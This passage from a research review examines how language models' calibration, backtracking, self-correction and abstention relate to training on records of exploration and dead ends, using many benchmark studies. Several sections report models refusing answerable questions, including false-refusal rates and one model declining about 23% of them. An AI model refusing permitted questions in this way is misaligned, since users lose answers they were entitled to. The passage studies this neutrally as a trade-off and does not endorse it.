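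This step, which they call calibration, does not calibrate stated confidence, because the forecaster predicts the size of a gain rather than its probability. They report no ECE or Brier score, but they do measure how often the forecaster ranks two proposals correctly, where chance is 50%, and how far its predictions exceed the real gains.

With only its original 100 records, the forecaster's ranking accuracy fell from 72% early in training to 37% at the end of an extended run, and its forecasts became much too optimistic. With regularly updated records, its accuracy was still 61% at the end. In the cleanest comparison, the same forecaster ranked the same proposals using each set of records. It ranked 46% of pairs correctly with the original records and 61% with the updated ones. So real results can improve a model's forecasts of research outcomes, at least when they are in its prompt. The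 forecaster's weights never changed, so the study doesn't show that training on such results would also improve its forecasts.

The choice of experiments also mattered. When Lin and colleagues ran randomly chosen proposals instead of the ones with the highest forecasts, the final gain was 10.8 rather than 17.1. In one case, the forecaster predicted that an optimizer change would score between +0.7 and +1.25 on a family of models called NanoChat, but it scored −1.46. Without updates to the forecaster, the change grew from 30% to 79% of Qwen's NanoChat proposals. Once the forecaster had the real result, the share fell to 8%. For this purpose, the most valuable dead ends were ideas that had looked promising, so a log loses more by leaving them out than by leaving out failures everyone expected.

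### Failed chemistry experiments

Bisht and colleagues recount that Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed attempts to make new compounds, well before today's language models existed. The model chose conditions for making new vanadium selenites more successfully than experienced chemists did. This result is encouraging for the use of failure records, but a comparison with chemists can't show how much the failures contributed. Measuring that would require a second model trained only on the successes.

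A recorded failure can also be specific to the conditions tried. *FREA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for models that judge whether a proposed chemical reaction is feasible. Two chemists labeled 751 reactions without knowing where they came from. They judged 79 of the 93 reactions with a recorded yield of zero to be feasible under other reasonable conditions. If developers taught a model that every zero-yield reaction is impossible, about 85% of those labels would be wrong by the chemists' standard. A recorded failure should lower a model's confidence in the reaction more for the conditions tried than for others.

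For training, Yu and colleagues used generated failures instead of recorded ones. Their software altered real reactions in five ways to produce reactions that probably wouldn't work, for example by swapping in similar ingredients from another reaction. They then further trained two copies of BARTSmiles, a model that processes molecules as strings of characters, to predict the products of the same recorded reactions. They also trained one copy to rank each real reaction above an altered version.

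The table gives each copy's AUROC for ranking feasible reactions above infeasible ones, in percent, so chance is 50.

| Source of the test reactions | Without generated failures | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals from chemistry-planning models | 77.8 | 77.0 |
| Zero-yield experiments | 76.5 | 80.8 |
| Reactions edited by language models | 66.8 | 69.4 |
| Reactions altered by the five methods | 64.5 | 73.5 |
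| Average | 71.4 | 75.2 |

The largest gain was on reactions altered in the same ways as the training examples. There was no gain on planning models' proposals, which such a model would screen in practice. Yu and colleagues trained each version only once, and no difference on any individual source was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

Better ranking also didn't lead to better decisions. Yu and colleagues used generated examples to choose, in advance, each model's cutoff for accepting a reaction. With these cutoffs, the original BARTSmiles had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on feasible and infeasible reactions) of 64.4%. The version trained with generated failures had 62.9%, although its AUROC was 2.4 points higher.

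Average AUROC fell by 6.4 points when all the generated failures came from one of the five methods, which applied a different reaction rule to the original ingredients. This was the only significant change in average AUROC among the versions compared. The chemists judged only 77% of this method's output infeasible, compared with about 93% for three of the other methods. The mislabeled reactions may not fully explain the drop, because the method differs from the others in other ways too. Still, the result resembles that of Ye and colleagues, whose models got worse when many of the "mistakes" in their training data were steps that could have been valid.

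### Steering a model with scientists' interventions

In *Metacognitive Steering* (2026), Karpf, Reth and colleagues tried to capture the moments when a scientist changes course, which can be among the most informative in research. They work at Autopoiesis Sciences, a company whose AI research assistant records how scientists use it. A scientist might tell the assistant to question an assumption, drop a hypothesis or follow up a weak result.

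For each such intervention, a language model wrote a counterpart on the same subject with a different attitude, for instance accepting a result instead of questioning it. The researchers ran Kimi 2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, on both versions and subtracted one set of internal activations from the other. The difference gives a direction v that represents the change in attitude. While the model writes, a controller adds a multiple of this direction to its activations h at four of its 61 layers:

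h ← h + α·v

Once per response, the controller uses the model's activations to choose among directions for exploring, working methodically and criticizing. The model's weights stay the same.

Karpf and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models on two open-ended research tasks. On one, the unsteered model settled on an approach early. The steered model kept returning to the alternatives, developed one in detail and then explained why it rejected it. On the other task, designing a rocket that lands on solid-fuel motors, the unsteered model again chose one concept early, while the steered model kept several parts of the design open for most of the run.

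This is closer to productive uncertainty than anything in the pull-request studies, because the steered model gave up a developed idea and stated what evidence would count against its final proposal. But the only evidence is the researchers' descriptions of runs on two tasks, neither of which had a known answer. They interpret the long exploration of the rocket design as good judgment, but note that on a familiar problem it could indicate indecision. Distinguishing good judgment from indecision would require tasks where some early ideas are right and the model should stick with them. The comparison did not measure calibration or abstention.

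The company also built a larger system around the steered model, and that system found eight security flaws in Linux's Bluetooth software that an outside laboratory reproduced. That is a substantial result, but the system also had a second trained model, a long-term memory and many tools. Karpf and colleagues didn't report a run of the same system without steering, so we don't know how much the scientists' interventions contributed. The interventions are proprietary, which makes it hard for anyone else to find out.

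### A direct test

Gong and colleagues have released data that could support the missing comparison. Researchers could train three copies of a model on the same projects, one on the ordered histories, one on shuffled histories and one on the final papers. They could then show each copy an unfinished project it had never seen and ask how likely the latest decision was to remain in effect until the end of the recorded history.

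In ResearchTrails, 76.3% of decisions did. A model that gave every decision a 76.3% chance would have a Brier score of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.5. If the ordered histories teach a model which ideas tend to fail, the first copy should do better than both this baseline and the other two copies.

The same projects could test whether a model abstains when it lacks the information to answer. A model should be able to tell from the history that the researchers in the token-merging project dropped their weighting idea. If asked why they dropped it, the model should reply that the history doesn't include a reason, but that the missing test results might explain it.

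## Confidence in models that explore and backtrack

Reasoning models write out objections and abandoned approaches as they answer a question, much like a record of a person's drafts and dead ends. They learn to do this mostly through RL or by imitating other models, so their traces are only indirect evidence about training on records of human work. The traces can still show whether exploring and backtracking are associated with accurate confidence.

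Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. They asked 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, two testing factual recall and four containing multiple-choice problems. The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. In the other three, the ordinary model had a higher AUROC, helped by the clue in the multiple-choice options.

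Greater accuracy doesn't explain why the reasoning model's confidence was more reliable. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions with one clear answer, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and the ordinary GLM-4 got 64%. Yet GLM-Z1's confidence matched its accuracy more closely (an ECE of 0.209 against 0.246) and better separated its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.721 against 0.643).

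The count of 33 may be slightly off. The published tables give identical scores, to three decimal places, for QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode on all six datasets, so one set is probably a copying error. Without Qwen3, the count is 27 of 30. The possible error matters because only the Qwen3 comparison uses the same weights with and without extended reasoning. The other pairs differ in training as well as in how they reason.

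Yoon and colleagues also cut traces short at ten evenly spaced points and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level each time. In one trace, the model's answer was Cleisthenes throughout. Its confidence rose when it recalled that he had created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. Across the two recall datasets, reasoning models generally became better calibrated as the trace went on, while their accuracy hardly changed. Ordinary models did not become better calibrated, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they began reasoning.

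This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning spoiled calibration. But they measured how often a model's repeated answers agreed, while Yoon and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence. A model's answers can agree too often even when its stated confidence is reasonable.

### Exploring and sounding doubtful

To find out which parts of a trace matter, Yoon and colleagues edited the traces of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it answer again from the edited version. They used GPT-4.1 for two of the edits. One removed or reworded hedges, and the other cut alternatives, revisions and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. A third edit removed the closing passage in which the model assessed its own confidence.

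| Trace the model read | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage on confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

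Accuracy stayed within a point of the original after every edit, so the changes in the other scores come from the model's confidence. Without hedges, the model became overconfident, and on TriviaQA it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. Its answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% mostly wrong, so AUROC rose. Its Brier score on TriviaQA also improved slightly, from 0.157 to 0.154. The hedges had kept the model's confidence lower and more varied but had not helped it identify its errors.

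Cutting the alternatives made both ECE and AUROC worse. On TriviaQA, ECE nearly quadrupled and rose above its level with no trace. This may be because the model's confidence in its answer depends partly on the argument it has just read. A trace without alternatives resembles a published proof, in which every step supports the conclusion. Including Pericles and a reason to reject him gives the model some grounds for confidence in Cleisthenes, and including two equally good candidates gives it grounds for doubt, but the word "perhaps" gives it no grounds for either.

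Cutting passages from the trace also shortens it and removes any hedges they contain, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of exploration. It covered only one model and two sets of factual questions.

Ordinary models also became better calibrated when they imitated this style. Yoon and colleagues put three traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in the prompt, and ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4, from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5, and from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE. GLM-4 had scored 0.084 in the main comparison, so its starting point here was unusually poor.

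Three examples can't teach a model which facts it has learned, so they more likely led the models to use information they already had. If training on process records worked only this way, a few examples in the prompt might have much of the same effect at far lower cost.

Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of a finished trace to make a reasoning model continue, but the extra reasoning did not consistently improve its calibration.

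### Correcting an error already on the page

The same word had a large effect in a different test. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, examined whether ordinary models correct a mistake in their own reply. He inserted a wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, into the model's reply and let the model continue. He then put the same statement in the user's message instead. The measure compares the two results:

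blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error from the user)

Across 14 models, the average blind spot was 64.5%. This figure is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when the error is its own rather than a user's. A model that recovers from 80% of users' errors and 40% of its own has a blind spot of 50%, and so does one that recovers from 10% and 5%. On school mathematics problems, the models averaged 88.1% accuracy when the error came from the user and 18.3% when it appeared in their own reply.

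The models had not made these errors themselves. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had actually made as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They were therefore able to correct at least that share, though the rest may have been beyond their ability.

Adding "Wait" after the inserted error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average and raised accuracy on the school problems from 18.3% to 79.6%. Yoon and colleagues probably saw no such gain because their models already reconsidered their answers, and because the study measured calibration. Every inserted answer in Tsui's test was also wrong, so doubting it was always right. His figures don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

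Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that contain too few corrections. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in SFT datasets. The median example had none in five ordinary datasets, while the medians in two large sets of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because reasoning traces are much longer and would contain more of almost any word.

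Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces with LoRA, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The model corrected more errors in mathematics, even though over 98% of the traces were not mathematical. Part of the reduction came from lower accuracy after users' errors. On the school problems, accuracy after the model's own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but accuracy after users' errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Without that fall, the blind spot would have shrunk from 97% to 44%, rather than to 35%.

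Training on corrections reduces the blind spot, but this doesn't prove that a lack of corrections caused it. Results from Qwen3-14B, which was trained to answer both with and without extended reasoning, suggest that the cause is more complicated. In thinking mode, it reached the right answer after 84% of the errors in its own reply. In ordinary mode, the same weights did so after only 12%, or 87% once Tsui added "Wait". The model had learned to correct itself but did so mainly in the format used for reasoning. Training on process records could have the same limitation if the records are in a format that users never trigger.

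Tsui's success with LoRA also contrasts with the experiments by Ye and colleagues, where LoRA barely taught models to correct themselves. Those models had been pretrained only on correct solutions. Llama's pretraining data presumably included many corrections, so a small adjustment may have been enough to bring out an existing skill.

Tsui measured accuracy, but Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested confidence in a similar way in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They showed a model's trace to a fresh copy of the model as if someone else had written it, asked the copy to look for flaws, and had it estimate the chance that the answer was right. This improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

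### Does low confidence cause backtracking?

If backtracking reflects real doubt, changing a model's internal confidence should change how often it backtracks. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues tested this in three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026). Each time a model proposed an answer in its reasoning trace, they had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations at low ratings from those at high ratings to get a direction for confidence, similar to those Karpf and colleagues used for scientists' attitudes.

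Adding this direction made words such as "Wait" 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to come next, and subtracting it made them 36 to 42 points more likely. When the researchers kept adding it after a model proposed an answer partway through a trace, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues also found a direction that separated the points where a model stopped from those where it went on. This direction changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but across its range it moved the confidence rating by only about 1 point, compared with 4 to 6. So training that only makes a model write "Wait" more often might leave its confidence unchanged.

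Much of the backtracking was also repetitive. The models stated an answer six to ten times per trace on average, but in 84–89% of traces it was the same answer every time. A mathematician's log of abandoned methods contains more information than a trace that repeatedly checks one answer.

The models' training may affect the link between confidence and stopping. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, which were trained with RL, the strength of the confidence direction correlated with whether the model stopped (0.49 and 0.64). In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned by imitating traces, that correlation was zero, although the direction was still related to the probability of a backtracking word. This is consistent with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B having copied some of the form of backtracking without all of its function, but the three models differ in too many ways to establish that. Cheng and colleagues also caution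 that steering shows what can change a model's behavior, which may not be what normally drives it.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for changes of mind without steering. They trained a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe could often predict the answer long before another model could do so from the text. The model kept writing out deliberation after its answer was largely settled. On harder science questions from GPQA-Diamond, the answer became predictable from the text and from the activations at about the same pace.

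Responses in which the probe's confidence stayed high throughout contained less backtracking, so backtracking is some evidence of internal doubt. But Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results on whether each instance of backtracking coincided with a change in the predicted answer. A new model trained on such traces would learn from a mixture of real and merely apparent doubt.

Models can backtrack without writing out their reasoning. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. They recorded its preferred answer after each of 30 passes. In 32% of runs on multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer and later switched to another, and its accuracy on these runs was 34% higher than on the rest. When Cui and Ye replaced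 the correct option with a wrong one, the model's probabilities stayed spread across the options. This resembles recognizing that no answer fits, but the model had no way to abstain, and the test had only 260 questions.

### When longer reasoning inflates confidence

Reasoning tends to raise a model's confidence, which is useful only if confidence rises more for right answers than for wrong ones. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports that confidence derived from token probabilities rose through correct reasoning traces, but in wrong ones it rose less or fell towards the end. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) finds most of the information about correctness near the end of the trace.

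Other models show no such difference. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability that a model for images and text gave to its eventual answer, which rose at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that calibration in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got worse with each step. Both models were instruction-tuned and prompted to reason step by step, so the results match what Yoon and colleagues found in ordinary models. Training can also target this difference directly. *CALIBER* (2026) trained a model to be calibrated before and after reasoning, and the model raised its confidence more when it was right.

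Even reasoning models can become worse calibrated when they reason more. Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On average, both accuracy and calibration improved with effort. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, where accuracy barely rose, ECE increased.

Some of the improvement may only be a side effect of accuracy, since an overconfident model's ECE falls when it gets more questions right, even if its confidence stays the same. Mei and colleagues therefore also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, which rose from low to high effort by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

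Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report a similar effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They removed the confidence labels that scientists had attached to statements in climate reports and had the model guess them. With more reasoning, the model increasingly overestimated the scientists' confidence. The task tests a skill that is useful for summarizing research, but it doesn't measure the model's confidence in its own answers. Accuracy rose to 88% when the model could search the web, perhaps because it could find the original sentences with their labels.

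*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that a model commits to an answer early and then writes text that supports it, which the paper calls "hypothesis lock-in". Its formal model assumes that confidence grows with each supporting token, while the chance of being right stays fixed from the start. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but the second doesn't hold for a model that backtracks to a better answer.

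Their data do not support the theory either. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, and ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every level of reasoning. These results can't both be true, because ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and average accuracy.

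*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect on problems with many solutions, such as listing every timetable without a clash. The study compared each model's confidence with the share of valid solutions it had found. Ordinary models typically listed a few solutions and were nearly certain that the list was complete. Reasoning models found more and were less confident, and longer traces were associated with lower confidence. The open models remained very overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.56.

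The findings are compatible if the effect depends on whether further reasoning turns up new evidence. A model that keeps looking for timetables may find one it had missed, and so have good reason to doubt that its list is complete, whereas a model trying to recall a date may have nothing more to find. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a trace in which gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" and was wrong. Longer reasoning also led to fewer abstentions.

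Yoon and colleagues did find gains on recall questions, but on those questions the trace could bring up rival answers such as Pericles. Once the model has considered the plausible rivals, further text may only repeat the answer it already favors. That would explain why forcing models to continue with "Wait" didn't reliably help, and how a reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary one and still do worse at high effort than at low effort.

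### Changing the training instead of the trace

Most of these experiments changed a trace, a prompt or a model's activations, but not its weights. When Yoon and colleagues cut the backtracking from a trace, they tested how the model used text it had already been trained to write, not how a model would behave if its training data had never contained backtracking. Such a model might be overconfident, or it might learn to explore through RL anyway, as the SWE-RL model did.

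Li, Du and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The SFT copy imitated long reasoning traces from a stronger model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The RL copy was rewarded for correct final answers. The third copy learned by *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own traces and the stronger model supplies the probabilities it would have given each token.

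Li and colleagues measured confidence by how sharply the model's probabilities favored a few next tokens. Like the "next-token confidence" of Alberghi and colleagues, this measure doesn't estimate the chance of being right, so ECE doesn't apply, but it can still rank problems and answers. The table shows how well confidence before any reasoning separated problems the model went on to solve from those it didn't. It also shows average accuracy when the researchers took the most common answer from all of a model's traces, and when they used only the most confident tenth.

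| Training | AUROC before reasoning | All traces (%) | Most confident tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| SFT on traces | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| RL | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

Before reasoning, the RL copy's confidence was worse than chance, so it tended to be more confident about problems it would fail. After reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of the four. The on-policy distillation copy's confidence was informative early in the trace, but late in the trace the copy became more confident when wrong than when right. A single calibration score for a whole model would not show either reversal.

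Imitating traces through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the model much more accurate, but its confidence before reasoning became slightly less informative. Filtering finished traces by confidence made results worse, although confidence was useful during reasoning. When Li and colleagues stopped low-confidence traces early enough to save 70% of the tokens, the SFT model's accuracy on one set of competition problems rose from 18.8% to 26.9%.

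The SFT data may explain part of this pattern. Li and colleagues kept only traces that ended in a correct answer, as Moon and colleagues did with Countdown. Li and colleagues also didn't train a copy of the model on the same solutions with the dead ends removed, so their comparison shows how training methods change confidence, but not what the dead ends contributed.

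## When models abstain and when they drop a hypothesis

Unlike open research questions, most of the questions in those confidence studies already had an answer. On most abstention tests, models that reason at length abstain less often when they should, although one might expect a model that has learned to explore and backtrack to notice when a question has no answer yet and say so.

### Questions with no available answer

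AbstentionBench, the test by Kirichenko and colleagues, contains 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Seventeen of the datasets already existed. The researchers made the other three by deleting the background information from mathematics and science questions, so each unanswerable question in those three has an answerable version. The table gives an example of each of the six kinds of question, with the abstention recall of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

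| Kind of question | Example | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No known answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79 |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*? | 53 |
| Out of date | What is the latest audience score of a current television series? | 95 |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | 73 |
| Missing context | A counselor advised Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? | 69 |
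| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the basketball tournament? | 82 |

The judge model classifies a reply as an abstention if it says "I don't know", asks for clarification, corrects the question's premise or gives an answer with enough caveats. Its classifications matched human labels 88% of the time. Its instructions include a label for whether the question calls for abstention, which could bias how it classifies borderline replies.

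Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. They measured abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. It fell from 66% to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and from 71% to 43% for s1.1, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points, respectively. The paper reports an average drop of 24%, which matches these figures only if it means percentage points. In relative terms, the reasoning models correctly abstained about a third less often.

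The reasoning traces show how this happens. When s1.1 was asked only how many bolts "it" takes in total, it wrote that it needed more context, then assumed the question was about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. On a question about a sliding ladder that omitted the ladder's length, it wrote several times that the length was missing, tried 5 and 6 meters, and picked one of the multiple-choice options. When the judge read the traces as well as the answers, it found more abstentions, but more of them were on questions that had an answer. So answers often leave out the doubt expressed in the trace, and that doubt is a less precise sign that a question is unanswerable than an abstention in the answer.

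Longer reasoning didn't improve recall. When the limit on s1.1's reasoning was raised from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed flat on one set of school mathematics problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 showed no consistent trend across its three effort settings. Its average recall of 66% was close to that of good ordinary models, so reasoning training doesn't always lead to a large drop in recall.

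The Tülu 3 models help locate the change because their developers released a version after each training stage. All started from Llama 3.1 base models and went through SFT, then *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and then RL with automatically checked answers.

| Stage | 8B accuracy (%) | 8B recall (%) | 70B accuracy (%) | 70B recall (%) |
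|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42 | 44 | 50 | 49 |
| SFT | 65 | 43 | 70 | 57 |
| DPO | 74 | 53 | 79 | 67 |
| RL | 75 | 51 | 79 | 66 |

Kirichenko and colleagues emphasize that RL reduced abstention, but the average drop was only one or two points. On questions with missing context, the 8B model's recall had already dropped sharply during SFT. They suggest the SFT data contained too few such questions. The gains at other stages are also hard to interpret, because the Tülu training data included examples from the same source as one of the test sets.

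The DeepSeek result is the most relevant to process records. That model learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning, which is full of hedges and second thoughts, and it abstained less as a result. If nearly all the traces it imitated ended in an answer, it could have learned to treat doubt as a step before answering.

### The same pattern in newer models

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models, up to GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 but not the generation after. It combined 7,500 unanswerable questions from AbstentionBench with 7,500 answerable ones and told the models that they could refuse. The four models tested without that hint answered more than 70% of the questions, although half were unanswerable.

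They also ran four models with and without extended thinking. The false refusal rates below aren't in the paper but follow from its other figures.

| Model | Accuracy, off → on (%) | Abstention recall, off → on (%) | False refusals, off → on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (high effort) | 61 → 77 | 79 → 63 | 12 → 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58 → 76 | 86 → 68 | 16 → 4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 68 → 75 | 85 → 76 | 8 → 8 |
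| MiMo V2.5 | 60 → 74 | 82 → 58 | 18 → 5 |

In three of the models, thinking reduced both correct and false refusals, which suggests that they became more likely to answer in general rather than worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Only Qwen3.7 Plus made fewer correct refusals without also making fewer false ones. For Luna, most of the drop in recall appeared at low effort, and higher effort reduced recall only slightly more.

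Models from different companies also make this trade-off differently. With thinking off, Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 92% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%, but Gemini also refused about 23% of the answerable ones, while Sol refused about 3%. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Lei and colleagues therefore gave each question its own penalty, based on language models' rankings of how harmful a failure would be. On a sample of 1,500 questions, these rankings correlated at 0.71 with human rankings.

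### Why better calibration can come with fewer abstentions

These results and the finding that exploring and backtracking improve calibration can both hold, because calibration describes the confidence attached to an answer, while abstention is a decision about whether to give one. Suppose a model faces 20 unanswerable questions, so any answer it gives is wrong. Before reasoning training, it abstains on 14 and answers the other 6 with 90% confidence. Afterwards, it answers all 20 with 5% confidence. Its ECE improves from 0.90 to 0.05, but its abstention recall falls from 70% to zero.

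The second model has the information it needs to abstain but doesn't use it. Real models have a milder form of this problem. In every comparison Lei and colleagues made, ranking responses by the model's stated confidence put useful responses ahead of serious mistakes more reliably than ranking them only by whether the model had answered or refused. The models' confidence therefore contained information that their decisions to answer didn't reflect.

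A model may also have more than one kind of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' stated confidence with a separate, calibrated measure and found only a weak correlation (about 0.3 to 0.4). Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but each measure helped to predict abstention even when the other was known. Training could therefore improve one signal while the model's decisions still depend partly on the other.

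The choice of questions matters too. Yoon and colleagues measured calibration on questions that have answers, where a model can learn to recognize a name it half remembers. Noticing that a question leaves out necessary information, such as a ladder's length, is a different skill. Practice at choosing between possible answers, such as Cleisthenes and Pericles, may not improve it.

### Following a stated scoring rule

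If the problem is that models aren't told how cautious to be, stating the penalty for an error should help. Kalai and colleagues use *behavioral calibration* to mean answering only when confidence exceeds the stated threshold t. They want existing benchmarks, including coding tests such as SWE-bench, to state such thresholds.

Dongsun Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Moon told the models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, which leads to the same decisions as the penalties described earlier. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the average rose to 91%.

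The threshold itself had little effect on abstention. With the added line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points. For one version, no fixed set of beliefs could justify the decisions on 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

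Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate their confidence. The prompt stated the probability that the model's own answer was correct, and the model had to either give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold changed its abstention rate by only 3.4 points. Applying the rule to a stated probability is therefore a partly separate skill from applying it to one's own uncertainty.

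A simple program did better than the models at t = 0.5. Moon asked each model in a new chat whether its answer was correct, adjusted the probability it gave using questions with known answers, and withheld the answer if the adjusted probability was below t. This let through 46% of answers at t = 0.5 and 4% at t = 0.9. But the program depended on the adjustment, and when Moon fitted the adjustment to one set of trivia questions and used it on a harder set at t = 0.75, the program scored worse than if it had never answered. A correction learned from records in one scientific field could fail in another for the same reason.

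Larger models respond more to confidence thresholds, but not reliably. Moon recounts that in Kalai and colleagues' later case study, four leading models abstained more as the threshold t rose. But at t = 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below a model that never answers, because too few of their attempted answers were right. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o instead abstained too often, declining to answer 47% of questions when told to abstain only below 10% confidence.

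*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examines models' stated confidence separately from their decisions to answer or abstain. As the penalty for errors rose, their stated confidence stayed the same, as it should, because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering, and on two sets of very hard questions they scored far below what they would have earned by abstaining. More accurate confidence alone would not have been enough to fix this, because the models weren't using their confidence to decide whether to answer.

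### When research agents ignore evidence

A model doing research forms a hypothesis, runs tests and has to decide whether the results still support it, so it rarely faces a single choice between answering and abstaining. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined this decision in more than 25,000 runs by AI agents across eight scientific domains.

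Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, mainly required following a known procedure. In others, the agent had to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a solution. It could add reagents, measure acidity and watch for colored solids, but it had a limited amount of the sample. The agents scored close to full marks on the more guided simulation tasks. On the hardest versions of identifying ions and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, even the best combination of model and software scored below 60%.

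The researchers paired GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B with two *scaffolds*. A scaffold is the software that prompts a model, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. In one scaffold, the model wrote its reasoning and tool requests as a single text. In the other, it used the structured tool calls built into the companies' interfaces.

To separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, they gave each model separate questions testing the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires. They then fitted a statistical model to predict task success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

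The small figure for the scaffold comes from comparing two simple loops that led agents to use tools in similar ways, while the three models differed widely in ability. A study with similar models and very different scaffolds, such as teams of agents that criticize one another, could have produced a different split.

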